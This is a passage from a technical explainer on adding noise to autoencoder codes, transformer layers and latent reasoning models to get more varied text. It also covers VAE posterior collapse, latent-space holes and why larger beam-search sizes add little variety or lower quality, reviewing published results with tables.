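Noise can be too weak to change any words, or so strong that the output is unrelated to the input. A developer who wants variety needs a level in between, where some words change and the new ones still fit. Pathak and colleagues measured how the Gemma autoencoder's output changed as σ increased. BERTScore, in the last row, compares the meaning of two texts using numerical representations of their words.

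| Measure | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.927 |
| Perplexity | 24.4 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 31.2 |
| BERTScore | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

Noise up to σ = 0.25 does almost no harm but adds almost no variety. At σ = 0.5 the wording starts to change, but perplexity rises by 28%, so many of the new words probably fit worse than the old ones.

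A second test used stronger noise and measured word similarity to the noise-free output. The Gemma autoencoder scored 0.995 at σ = 1, 0.943 at σ = 1.5 and 0.573 at σ = 2. The score at σ = 1 looks better than the BLEU score at σ = 0.5, so the two tests' results don't belong on one curve. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a gentler decline in another autoencoder, which reproduced text almost perfectly at low noise, with an accuracy of about 0.92 at moderate noise, and noticeably less well at higher noise.

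These researchers built their autoencoders for latent diffusion models, not to create variety with noise. Such models generate a code by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. The finished code always contains small errors, so the decoder has to tolerate them. Meshchaninov and colleagues trained their decoder to do this by blanking out or blurring parts of the encoder's input features and setting some of the numbers in the codes to zero. It could then reproduce a text almost perfectly at σ = 1.

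A decoder that maps every noisy copy of a code back to the same sentence protects quality but reduces variety, because five draws of noise give that sentence five times. To get good alternatives from noise, a developer would need a decoder that responds to small shifts in the code with different sentences of similar meaning.

A common test of whether a latent space is smooth in this way is to decode points between two real codes. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) does this for 100 pairs of texts, with 101 evenly spaced points per pair. Perplexity rose between the two ends, but its peak was about a third as high when the encoder was trained together with the diffusion model as when the diffusion model's errors could not influence the encoder. However, the test measures only fluency, so a phrase like "a tired golden cat" would pass even if its meaning were wrong.

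A developer can also have a model generate the codes instead of adding random noise. Pathak and colleagues trained a diffusion model to produce codes for captions of a given image. They drew five codes for each of 24 images and decoded each code once. On average, two captions of the same image differed in 83% of their words. Captions of one picture still described a squirrel near a white pillar, but their details differed. When they instead decoded one code five times at a temperature of 1, the captions differed in only 1.6% of their words, so the code determines nearly all of the wording in this system. Large changes to the code can be harmless if the decoder can use the new code.

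### When the decoder ignores the code

Much of the earlier research used variational autoencoders, or VAEs. The encoder of a VAE gives a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and the program draws the code from that Gaussian distribution. A VAE therefore has noise built into its training. The training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the sentence x from the code z. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution for the sentence, q(z|x), moves away from a fixed standard Gaussian, p(z). Its weight, β, is 1 in a plain VAE. The penalty pulls the codes of different sentences together, which should fill the gaps between them.

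The penalty can push the model to give every sentence the same standard Gaussian. This reduces the penalty to zero, but the code no longer identifies the sentence, a failure called posterior collapse. The decoder can still write grammatical text by predicting each word from the previous ones. In *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe a code that contains much more noise than useful information and a decoder that becomes insensitive to it.

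Adding noise to a fully collapsed model has no effect. With greedy decoding, it writes the same sentence for every input at every σ. Fluency stays constant as the noise increases, which could be mistaken for robustness if nobody checked the content. Collapse can also affect only some coordinates. Shao and colleagues found this in their model and prevented it by removing the reward for reducing any coordinate's penalty below a set minimum.

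Developers can also weaken the penalty on the whole code, but Zhang and colleagues found that the methods that prevented collapse, including this one, tended to bring the gaps back.

### Are there holes in the latent space?

Xu and colleagues examined the gaps in a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable penalty β, here set to 0.35. They trained it on Yelp restaurant reviews, using 80 numbers per code. The model is tiny and uses LSTMs, which transformers have since largely replaced, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the study tracked the codes themselves, which few other studies have done.

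One of the 80 coordinates predicted the sentiment of a review with about 75% accuracy. To reverse the sentiment, the researchers moved this coordinate by one or two standard deviations, or to the most extreme value in the training data, and left the other 79 unchanged. Because these shifts were directed rather than random, σ in the table is the coordinate's standard deviation across the training reviews, not a noise scale.

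| Shift | Example output | Target sentiment reached | BLEU against the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (input) | the pizza is offered without toppings and it 's lacking in flavor | | |
| σ | the pizza is offered in toppings and it 's lacking in pittsburgh sauce | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| 2σ | the pizza is more than fresh and your food is lacking in flavor | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| Extreme | the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte | 88.1% | 4.6 |

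Once the sentiment changes reliably, the output no longer mentions the pizza. Some loss of BLEU is unavoidable because a positive review needs different words, but a score of 4.6 means that hardly any of the input is left.

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to regions of the latent space that contain few or no training codes, and they offer two kinds of evidence. First, they calculated how probable the codes of 1,000 test reviews were, given where the training codes lay. The further they shifted the test codes, the less probable those codes became. Random noise could shift codes even further. Moving each of the 80 coordinates by about one standard deviation would give a total shift of √80, or about 9, in the units of the table.

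Second, they compared the shape of the latent space for text and for images. They used a mapping algorithm to check whether the region that holds nearly all the codes was in one piece. It was for images, but for text it was split into many separate pieces at every resolution they tried. This makes sense, because one picture can fade gradually into another, but no word lies halfway between "pizza" and "service".

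Their remedy was to confine part of the code to a small region and fill that region with training sentences. They gave 16 of the 80 coordinates a mean of the form

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

where the three weights p are positive and add up to 1. Every mean then lies in a triangle with corners e₁, e₂ and e₃. Extra training terms keep the corners apart and spread the sentences over the triangle. To change the sentiment, the program moves the 16 coordinates to the positive or negative corner.

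This reached the target sentiment in 60.2% of cases, only slightly more often than the 2σ shift, but its BLEU score of 33.7 was nearly three times as high. The output also still mentioned the pizza, though the sentence was imperfect ("the pizza is full of spicy and it 's delicious"). When the researchers removed the term that spreads sentences over the triangle, success fell to 12.3%. This supports their explanation, since the corners were of little use unless training had covered the area around them.

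### Are the holes empty?

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for holes by examining the decoder's output instead of counting training codes. They trained five kinds of VAE on each of four datasets, with 32 numbers per code. A program then moved through the latent space in tiny steps, divided the change in the output by the change in the code, and recorded a hole where the ratio was unusually large.

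The program found holes throughout the latent space. In one cube about 0.1 wide, in a space more than 5 wide, it found over 200 holes along 85 lines. Some of this may be due to the method, which counts a point as a hole if its ratio is far above the typical one, since most skewed sets of numbers contain such points. But on each dataset, the models with denser holes tended to write worse text, as measured by higher perplexity.

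The researchers then compared sentences from holes with sentences from points right next to them, and with the output of an untrained decoder. These are the average perplexities for the plain VAE:

| Dataset | Holes | Neighbouring points | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
| Yahoo | 872 | 831 | 18,736 |
| SNLI | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |

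Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, perplexity was only about 1% to 15% higher in the holes than next to them. But the meaning changed completely. One hole decoded to "a crowd smiles at people", while its neighbour decoded to "an old man plays with his dogs". The untrained decoder produced strings of random words.

Li and colleagues conclude that the holes hold information, contrary to Xu and colleagues' proposal that they are vacant. They reason that vacant holes should have made the output as bad as an untrained decoder's, and it was far better.

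Comparing a trained decoder with an untrained one does not establish whether a hole in the latent space contains anything. An untrained decoder produces ungrammatical text from every region, while a trained one has learned which words tend to follow each other and can use this whatever code it receives. The trained decoder may therefore produce passable sentences from a hole even if the hole is empty.

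The two groups also define a hole differently. Xu and colleagues mean a region with few training codes, while Li and colleagues mean one where the output changes abruptly. A region could easily be empty of training codes and still produce readable sentences. Zhang and colleagues use a third definition, a mismatch between the distribution of the codes and the standard Gaussian, and by that definition plain text VAEs have no holes. Xu's and Li's groups agree that a code in a hole tends to produce worse text, which may have nothing to do with the original sentence.

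### Meaning can fail before grammar

These results suggest that noise could ruin content preservation while the output still looks fluent, though none of the studies tested this directly. A possible reason is that grammar is largely the same for every sentence, so a decoder can store it in its weights and apply it to a damaged code. The content of a particular sentence is only in the code. If noise destroys it, even a very strong decoder can only guess, and may produce a fluent sentence about something else.

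The hole sentences fit this, and so does a failed experiment by Pathak and colleagues. They tried to build an autoencoder from the Gemma model with an older design, but its BLEU score was 0.014, so it reproduced almost nothing of the input. Yet the perplexity of its output was 10.4, well below the 24.1 of the original texts. Repetitive text can also have a low perplexity, so this does not prove that the output was well written, but the failed model would have scored very well on a fluency check based on perplexity.

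Fluency can also degrade before meaning, though. In the noise test on their successful Gemma autoencoder, perplexity had already risen by 28% at σ = 0.5, while BERTScore had barely changed. That decoder had learned to copy a text word for word from its code, so it probably relied less on its own predictions of the next word. A few corrupted words then made the text less fluent but left its meaning mostly intact.

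## What happens when noise is added inside a large language model?

A large language model has more places to add noise than an autoencoder, where the obvious place is the single code that the text is compressed into. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector called an embedding and pass it through a stack of blocks, often about 30. In each block, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes it. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream, which carries information from block to block. After the last block, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the residual stream.

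Noise added to an embedding enters before the first block, so all later computation starts from a distorted token. Noise added to the attention output distorts only what one block has gathered from the earlier text. Noise added to the residual stream distorts the sum of everything computed so far. A developer can try any of these without retraining the model.

### Scaling the noise to the model

As with autoencoders, the harm a given σ does depends on the size of the values the noise is added to, which varies greatly between language models. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for models built on GPT-2, but only 0.01 to 0.03 for those built on Llama-3.2-1B.

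Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, set σ separately for each model:

σ = 0.175 × median over blocks of RMS(l)

RMS(l) is the root mean square (the square root of the average of the squares) of the numbers in the residual stream after block l. σ is 0.35 when the median is 2 and 7 when the median is 40.

Each draw of noise is then about 17.5% as long as a typical vector in the stream. Noise stays in the stream once added, so it accumulates across blocks. If one independent draw were added after each of 16 blocks, the combined noise would be about √16 × 0.175 = 0.7 times as long as a typical vector, before any amplifying or dampening by later blocks.

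### Fifty stories from one instruction

Khalid and colleagues wanted short Arabic stories for the Early Grade Reading Assessment, a reading test for young children. The stories can have at most 60 words and must follow other strict rules, such as using the present tense and including both a boy and a girl. The plots also need to vary, because children may answer from memory if they already know a similar story.

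The researchers gave the same instruction to five models with at most 9 billion parameters each and collected 50 stories from each model under each condition. The baseline was sampling at a temperature of 1 without noise. Two conditions raised the temperature to 1.8, one with top-k sampling (k = 40) and one with top-p sampling (p = 0.9). The other four added noise while the model was writing but left the instruction undisturbed.

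In most of the noise conditions, the noise was strongest at the first token and then faded. At step t, the program multiplied σ by

½ × (1 + cos(πt/H))

where H is the step at which the noise reaches zero. Halfway there, the noise has half its original strength. The idea is that noise early on leads to an unusual plot, and the model can then finish the story undisturbed.

The adaptive attention method instead scales the noise by how concentrated the model's attention is. Attention has several parallel heads, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. Khalid and colleagues reasoned that a model is likely to repeat itself when its heads concentrate on very few tokens, so they multiplied σ by the average of the heads' largest weights. If two heads have largest weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the multiplier is 0.6.

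The first result is the collapse rate, the share of stories that were unusable because they were repetitive or incoherent:

| Condition | Phi-4-mini | AceGPT 8B | Fanar 9B | ALLaM 7B | Jais 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive attention noise | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention noise | 44% | 0% | 34% | 28% | 4% |
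| Embedding noise | 100% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| High T, top-k | 50% | 84% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| High T, top-p | 66% | 80% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Residual noise caused no collapse in 250 stories, while embedding noise ruined every story by Phi-4-mini. Khalid and colleagues suggest that Phi-4-mini's Arabic embeddings are fragile because the model was trained on less Arabic, and that noise added at the embeddings passes through every later block.

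Noise strength could also be part of the reason. The paper gives a formula for σ only for residual noise. Embeddings are usually much smaller than the residual stream in later layers, since each block adds to the stream. If the researchers used the same σ for both, the embeddings received far stronger noise relative to their size.

A similar doubt applies to the adaptive method. Its multiplier is at most 1, so it may have prevented collapse simply by adding less noise. A comparison with constant noise of the same average strength would have tested this.

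### Was the loss of quality minimal?

According to the paper's abstract, residual noise has "minimal quality or constraint cost". The next table shows the scores before and after adding it. The Vendi score is roughly the number of clearly different stories among the 50. Quality is the average of four marks, each out of 10, for readability, logic, grammar and language.

| Model | Vendi score | Quality | Change in quality |
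|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 7.23 → 7.30 | +0.07 |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 7.97 → 8.33 | +0.36 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 5.78 → 5.11 | −0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 4.64 → 3.67 | −0.97 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 8.08 → 6.97 | −1.11 |

Diversity rose in all five models, but the drop in quality was "minimal" in only two. The other three lost between 0.67 and 1.11 points. Phi-4-mini also broke more of the seven rules the researchers checked, 3.94 per story instead of 3.16.

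In the paper's statistical tests, only the loss for Jais was significant, though the other losses were not necessarily small. The result for Phi-4-mini is puzzling because its published averages and standard deviations imply a gap of about four standard errors, which a test on 50 stories per condition should have detected.

Khalid and colleagues conclude that the better a model's stories are without noise, the less their quality drops when noise is added. Jais is an exception, because it had the highest quality without noise but lost the most quality when noise was added. It also gained the most diversity, so its result looks more like an ordinary trade-off between the two.

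The adaptive method was less reliable than you would expect from its collapse rates. On Fanar, it lowered both diversity (Vendi score, from 8.47 to 8.10) and quality (from 7.97 to 6.39).

High temperature did worse on most models. It lowered ALLaM's quality to about 5 and raised the reading level of its stories from grade 3 to grade 5 or 6, because flatter probabilities make rarer words more likely. But T = 1.8 is extreme, and the researchers did not tune it for each model. On Jais, high temperature with top-k sampling raised the Vendi score to 6.37 without lowering quality. A lower temperature might have worked on the other models too.

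The noise also had only one setting, 0.175, so the study cannot show how quality changes as noise increases. A language model, GPT-5.3 Chat, gave all the quality scores, and no human readers checked them.

### Can a model learn to use noise?

None of these five models had been trained with the noise. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could make noise useful. Their method, also called PRISM, leaves the words of the prompt intact and adds noise only to the embeddings of special tokens, such as the markers for the start of a text or the end of a speaker's turn.

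The researchers collected drafts from eight language models for 10,000 writing prompts, discarded the weak drafts, and used a program to pick four per prompt that differed in meaning. They then fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these drafts, adding new noise at every training step.

Each model then wrote 30 stories for each of 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, and 100 from BookMIA, where the task is to continue the opening of a book. The diversity score is 100 × (1 − s), where s is the average similarity between the embeddings of stories for the same prompt. Two language models scored quality from 0 to 100.

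The table compares PRISM with plain fine-tuning, which used no noise and four randomly chosen drafts per prompt. Each cell shows the score without noise during text generation, followed by the score with noise.

| Model and prompts | Plain, diversity | Plain, quality | PRISM, diversity | PRISM, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WritingPrompts | 30.9 → 33.4 | 43.7 → 40.5 | 37.7 → 41.4 | 45.4 → 51.0 |
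| Qwen, BookMIA | 19.9 → 24.2 | 38.9 → 34.7 | 29.3 → 32.1 | 39.2 → 41.3 |
| Llama, WritingPrompts | 29.6 → 36.3 | 41.7 → 35.2 | 36.0 → 39.6 | 46.6 → 48.8 |
| Llama, BookMIA | 17.4 → 25.2 | 37.2 → 33.9 | 26.1 → 29.8 | 38.5 → 40.7 |

Adding noise increased diversity in every case. It lowered quality by 3.2 to 6.5 points in the plain models but raised it by 2.1 to 5.6 points in the PRISM models.

PRISM differs from plain fine-tuning in both its training noise and its choice of drafts. Another version of the model, trained with noise on randomly chosen drafts, helps to separate the two effects. When noise was added during writing, this version scored 1.7 to 10.7 points higher on quality than the plain model with the same noise, at similar or higher diversity. Training with noise therefore makes noise less harmful. But in three of the four tests, this version still had slightly lower quality than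 the plain model without noise, so the choice of drafts mattered too.

The varied drafts also produced most of the extra diversity. On WritingPrompts, Qwen scored 30.9 after plain fine-tuning, 40.1 after training on the varied drafts with no noise at all, and 41.4 with full PRISM. What the noise mainly added was quality, by 4.3 to 9.2 points over the same drafts without noise. (The paper's text gives 6 to 9 points, which does not match its own table.)

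In one example from the paper, the prompt is about a woman who finds a letter in her grandmother's attic. Nine of ten stories from the plain model led to a tearful reunion with a long-lost relative. The ten PRISM stories included a time loop, a thriller about old family crimes, and a quiet story in which the letter turns out to be unimportant.

### How could noise select an answer?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the model learns to treat the noise as a selector, so that one draw leads to the thriller and another to the time loop. At each training step, the model receives a prompt x and noise N, and one of the four drafts, y, is the target. Training minimises the average of −log p(y | x, N), which is small when the model gives the target a high probability. With A for the set of four drafts, this loss splits into two terms:

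−log p(y | x, N) = −log p(A | x, N) − log p(y | A, x, N)

The first term is small when the model puts its probability on any of the good drafts. The second is small when the model gives the target draft more probability than the other good ones. According to the paper, the model can more easily follow one story selected by the noise than spread its probability across four stories at every word. New noise during writing then leads to a different story.

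However, the loss does not reward strong selection. The program draws the noise independently of the target, so the noise contains no clue about which draft is coming. Suppose all four drafts are equally likely. A model that ignores the noise and gives each draft a probability of ¼ has an average second term of log 4 = 1.386. A model that lets the noise pick a favourite, with a probability of 0.7 for the favourite and 0.1 for each of the others, does worse:

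−¼ log 0.7 − ¾ log 0.1 = 1.816

The favourite is wrong three times in four, and each miss adds a lot to the term. But a weak preference adds almost nothing. With a probability of 0.28 for the favourite and 0.24 for each of the others, the term is 1.389.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues concede that a model can reach the best possible loss while ignoring the noise. They attribute the solution that training selects to how training proceeds over a limited number of steps, and say they observed this rather than derived it.

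Their results are consistent with the noise having a weak influence on which story the model writes. When they trained a model with noise and then turned the noise off, its diversity was 1.4 to 2.4 points lower than that of a model trained on the same drafts without noise. This would be expected if the choice of story had come to depend partly on the noise, since turning it off would favour the same kind of story every time. But most of the diversity remained, so it must have come mainly from ordinary sampling. A more direct test would be to generate several stories with the same draw of noise and check whether they are more alike than stories with different draws.

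The noise may improve quality simply because the model was trained with it. A Qwen embedding has 3,584 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.005 almost always has a length close to 0.005 × √3,584 = 0.30. The special tokens were therefore about 0.30 away from their original positions throughout PRISM training. Turning the noise off returns them to those positions, which training never used, and this could lower quality even if the noise selects nothing.

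The noise still has to be the right size. At σ = 0.005, the noise vector is 38% as long as a typical Qwen embedding. At σ = 0.05, it is nearly four times as long as the embedding. Diversity on WritingPrompts then rises from 41.4 to 45.7, but quality falls from 51.0 to 34.0. The results for weak noise are harder to trust, because the diversity score at σ = 0.001 is only 32.2, while the model trained on the same drafts with no noise scored 40.1.

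### Noise on the text so far

In an experiment by Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, noise left the surface of the text intact while the topic changed. Naparstek's model predicts a vector for the next token and then takes the token whose embedding is closest. To vary the output, Naparstek disturbs the embeddings of the prompt and of the words already written. The program replaces each embedding z with

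(1 − s) × z + s × ε

and rescales the result to a fixed length. Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and s sets how much of it enters the mixture.

With noise at s = 0.5, the output had almost no repetition, and its share of distinct words was 0.910, against 0.911 without noise, but the content changed. Given the prompt "In the summer of 1969, humanity achieved something remarkable when", the model without noise continued with the discovery that life on Earth consists of bacteria and eukaryotes. With noise, it wrote about the launch of humanity's first satellite, which actually happened in 1957.

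Both continuations are wrong, so the noise did not destroy correct content here. It may not have caused the change of topic either, because the model also starts every run from random vectors. When Naparstek repeated runs with new starting vectors, two runs had only about a fifth of their distinct words in common. The two surface measures are also easy to satisfy, since a random list of words would score well on both.

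### Noise in models that reason without words

Math problems make content easier to check because the answer is either right or wrong. Some recent models reason in vectors and write out only the answer. Since they sample no words while reasoning, many follow the same reasoning path every time they are given the same problem, unless researchers add noise.

Researchers judge models with added noise by single-try accuracy, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and by coverage, the share solved in at least one of N attempts. Noise can lower single-try accuracy but raise coverage, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one than copies of a slightly better attempt. The gain in coverage is smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together.

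In *Latent-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with noisy reasoning had the best single-attempt accuracy of the methods compared on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. With noise, it solved about half of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Each of its reasoning vectors is a weighted average of the embeddings of likely next tokens. The noise changes only the weights, so the vector remains an average of real embeddings, but strong noise can still lead to reasoning that never ends.

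You et al. found that coverage peaked at moderate diversity, so more variety does not always increase it. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. On GSM8K, a test of school math problems, one model solved 44.5% in a single attempt without dropout and 64.9% in at least one of 16 attempts with it. Another model improved only from 37.5% to 39.7%. Because the single attempts had no dropout, these figures do not show how much dropout lowered the accuracy of each attempt.

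Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, also used an undisturbed attempt as their starting point. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, two noisy attempts could have slightly lower coverage than one undisturbed attempt. A single noisy attempt cannot solve more problems than two attempts together, so it must have been less accurate than the undisturbed one.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small network to set the noise. At each reasoning step, it takes the model's current vector as input and sets the mean and standard deviation of the noise for every coordinate. Fixed noise often produced a greater variety of answers than this learned noise but solved fewer problems. On one model, the best of 32 attempts with fixed noise typically multiplied the odds of the right first answer token by about 1.4, compared with about 6.3 for learned noise. Part of that gain may come from steering rather than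 variety, because the learned noise can have a nonzero mean, which would push the reasoning in a chosen direction.

A model can also be trained from the start to turn noise into reasoning. The model in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) starts from pure noise and refines it into a reasoning code in 20 steps, so each draw can lead to a different line of reasoning. It did better than earlier models of this kind on a test of reasoning diversity. An encoder and a decoder, trained beforehand, define the codes. Adding noise to the codes during that earlier training raised the share of GSM8K problems the model solved from 44.5% to 47.1%.

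It is less clear whether a model trained with noise still needs it afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, PRISM solved 7 with noise and 5 without, a difference too small to rely on. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), models trained to reason in noisy mixtures of token embeddings solved about as many problems as ordinary reasoning models with one attempt at each, and more with 32. They did best when they reasoned in ordinary words during the test.

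## Why does varying the beam size give little variety?

Raising the beam size k often leaves the output unchanged, because the model's probabilities stay the same. When a larger beam finds a different sentence, most of the words tend to be the same, and at very large beam sizes the new sentence is often worse.

### When a larger beam changes the winner

Suppose a model writes two-word headlines for the vacuum review. After "Great", the next word is "vacuum" (0.4), "suction" (0.35) or "product" (0.25). After "Lightweight", it is "vacuum" (0.9) or "design" (0.1). The table gives the probability of each headline for two versions of the model, which differ only in how likely they are to open with "Great" or "Lightweight". Other opening words have a combined probability of 0.1.

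| Headline | "Great" 0.5, "Lightweight" 0.4 | "Great" 0.7, "Lightweight" 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Great vacuum | 0.200 | 0.280 |
| Great suction | 0.175 | 0.245 |
| Great product | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Lightweight vacuum | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Lightweight design | 0.040 | 0.020 |

With k = 1, the search keeps only "Great" after the first step and returns "Great vacuum" in both versions. With k = 2, it keeps both openings and compares all five headlines. In the left-hand version it now returns "Lightweight vacuum". In the right-hand version it still returns "Great vacuum", as would any larger beam, because that is the most probable headline. The result changes only if "Lightweight" is more than 44% (0.4/0.9) as probable as "Great".

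The runner-up also matters if the user asks for the whole beam. In the right-hand version, it is "Great suction". The search kept "Lightweight" for one step and then dropped it, so both surviving headlines begin with "Great".

Beam search can fill its beam with continuations of a single partial sentence. Suppose the beam size is 5 and one partial sentence is ten times as probable as each of its rivals. If its five best next words all have probabilities above 0.1, those five continuations fill the beam, and they are identical except for the last word. The search cannot return to an opening it has dropped, and in longer sentences this narrowing happens repeatedly. In *Diverse Beam Search*, Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the candidate image captions from one beam were near-duplicates that mostly differed towards the end.

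### A ceiling on random beam sizes

Lin and colleagues kept one sentence from a beam of random size rather than using the whole beam, but human judges did not find the outputs more varied. Simple arithmetic limits what this method can achieve.

For a given input, each beam size always produces the same sentence. If a program draws from m sizes, uniformly and independently, two calls use the same size with probability 1/m. Their outputs are then identical, with a self-BLEU of 100 and a diversity score of 0. Let D be the average diversity score of two outputs from different sizes. The expected score is

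(1 − 1/m) × D

and since D cannot exceed 100, the expected score cannot exceed 100(1 − 1/m). Averaging over the ten pairs that five outputs make, as Lin and colleagues did, leaves this ceiling unchanged, because every pair has the same expected score.

| Beam sizes | Ceiling on diversity | Average number of different sizes in five calls |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 5} | 50 | 1.9 |
| {1, 5, 10} | 66.7 | 2.6 |
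| {1, 5, 10, 15} | 75 | 3.1 |

Five calls that choose among four beam sizes must repeat at least one output, and on average they use only about three of the sizes. Style sampling scored 58.29 on Yelp, which no model could be expected to match by alternating between two beam sizes, however different the two outputs were.

Real scores should be far below the ceiling, which assumes that outputs from different beam sizes have nothing in common. If they differ only as much as the two restaurant rewrites, which scored 29 on sequences of up to four words, the expected score with four sizes is 22. If the three larger beams also produce the same output and only greedy decoding differs, two calls give different outputs with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8, and the expected score falls to 11.

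Running each size once would avoid the repeats but waste computation. The four searches extend up to 1 + 5 + 10 + 15 = 31 partial sentences at each step to produce four outputs, some of which may be the same. A single beam of 15 needs about half the computation and produces 15 different sentences, though they may differ only slightly.

### Very large beams find shorter sentences

Adding much larger beams to the list for more variety is a bad idea because they can lower quality. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam size for eight language pairs and found that in almost all cases translation quality rose to a peak and then fell as the beam grew. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. They attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations.

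A large beam can return an empty translation because every additional token has a probability below 1 and so lowers the probability of the sentence. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence before writing anything, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A small beam drops the empty translation at the first step, because many real words have probabilities above 0.001 and fill the beam. A large enough beam keeps it and returns it as the most probable output.

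Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) showed how common this is in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* by finding the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Their program explores one continuation at a time and abandons a partial translation once it is less probable than a complete one already found. This never discards the most probable translation, because adding words cannot raise a partial translation's probability.

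| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (k = 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (k = 10) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, as expected, since each added token lowers a translation's probability. A larger and better model still preferred the empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences. Ordinary beam search did well because it missed these empty translations. Even with a beam size of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

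Large beams lower quality mostly by producing translations that are cut off too early, rather than empty ones, according to *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021). The same study found that training data with too many short sentences contributes to the problem. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) adds that a larger beam reaches the end marker sooner and then favours the shortest of its finished candidates. BLEU exaggerates the decline because it penalises short output directly, but a translation with only three quarters of the expected words must have left something out.

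### Does correcting for length solve the problem?

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides a sentence's log-probability by its length, so that the search favours the highest average per token. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) argue that solving the length problem also solves the beam problem. Their uncorrected system lost over 20 BLEU points when the beam size rose from 10 to 1,000, while systems with a correction were much more stable.

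Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, found nearly the same on 1,000 sentences translated from English to French:

| BLEU | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| With length normalisation | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |

Normalisation cuts the loss between k = 5 and k = 500 from 21.8 points to 0.9. Koehn and Knowles had also found that normalisation helped, although quality still dropped once the beam size passed 30 to 50.

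Stahlberg and Byrne are more pessimistic. On about half of their test set, exact search scored 27.2 without normalisation and 36.4 with it, against 37.0 for plain beam search with k = 10. They conclude that normalisation roughly corrects the length but doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model. The remaining gap is only 0.6 points, though, and another of their results supports Murray and Chiang. When they forced exact search to produce translations as long as the human ones, it scored 37.9, more than beam search. A more thorough search therefore did no harm once the length was right, although a real system doesn't know the right length in advance.

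Large beams cause other problems besides short output. Cohen and Beck (2019) studied translation, summarisation and image captioning in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*. Large beams disproportionately returned sentences with a very improbable word near the start, followed by words that were highly probable given that beginning. These sentences tended to score worse than less probable ones without the pattern. When Cohen and Beck stopped the search from choosing words far less probable than the best one available, the decline in quality with larger beams disappeared. An empty translation is an extreme case of this pattern, since its only token is a very improbable end marker. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) mentions another problem, in which the model copies the source sentence instead of translating it. This happens more often with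 large beams if the training data contain such copies.

Meister and colleagues explain the success of small beams with a theory from linguistics, that people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. They measure the information in a token by its surprisal, −log p, which is high for improbable tokens. In the example above, the good translation has 20 tokens with a surprisal of 0.36 each, 7.13 in total. The empty translation has a single token with a surprisal of 6.91. Exact search minimises the total, so it returns the empty translation. A small beam rarely keeps a token with such a high surprisal, so it tends to return the evenly spread sentence.

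If this explanation is right, penalising high surprisals should keep a thorough search from lowering quality. One of their penalties sums the squared surprisals, which gives 2.5 for the good translation and 47.7 for the empty one. Even at a weight of 0.01, this penalty makes the good translation score higher than the empty one. In their tests, penalties of this kind kept BLEU at about 36 even with k = 500. Other explanations could also account for this result, because the penalties also rule out Cohen and Beck's improbable early words.

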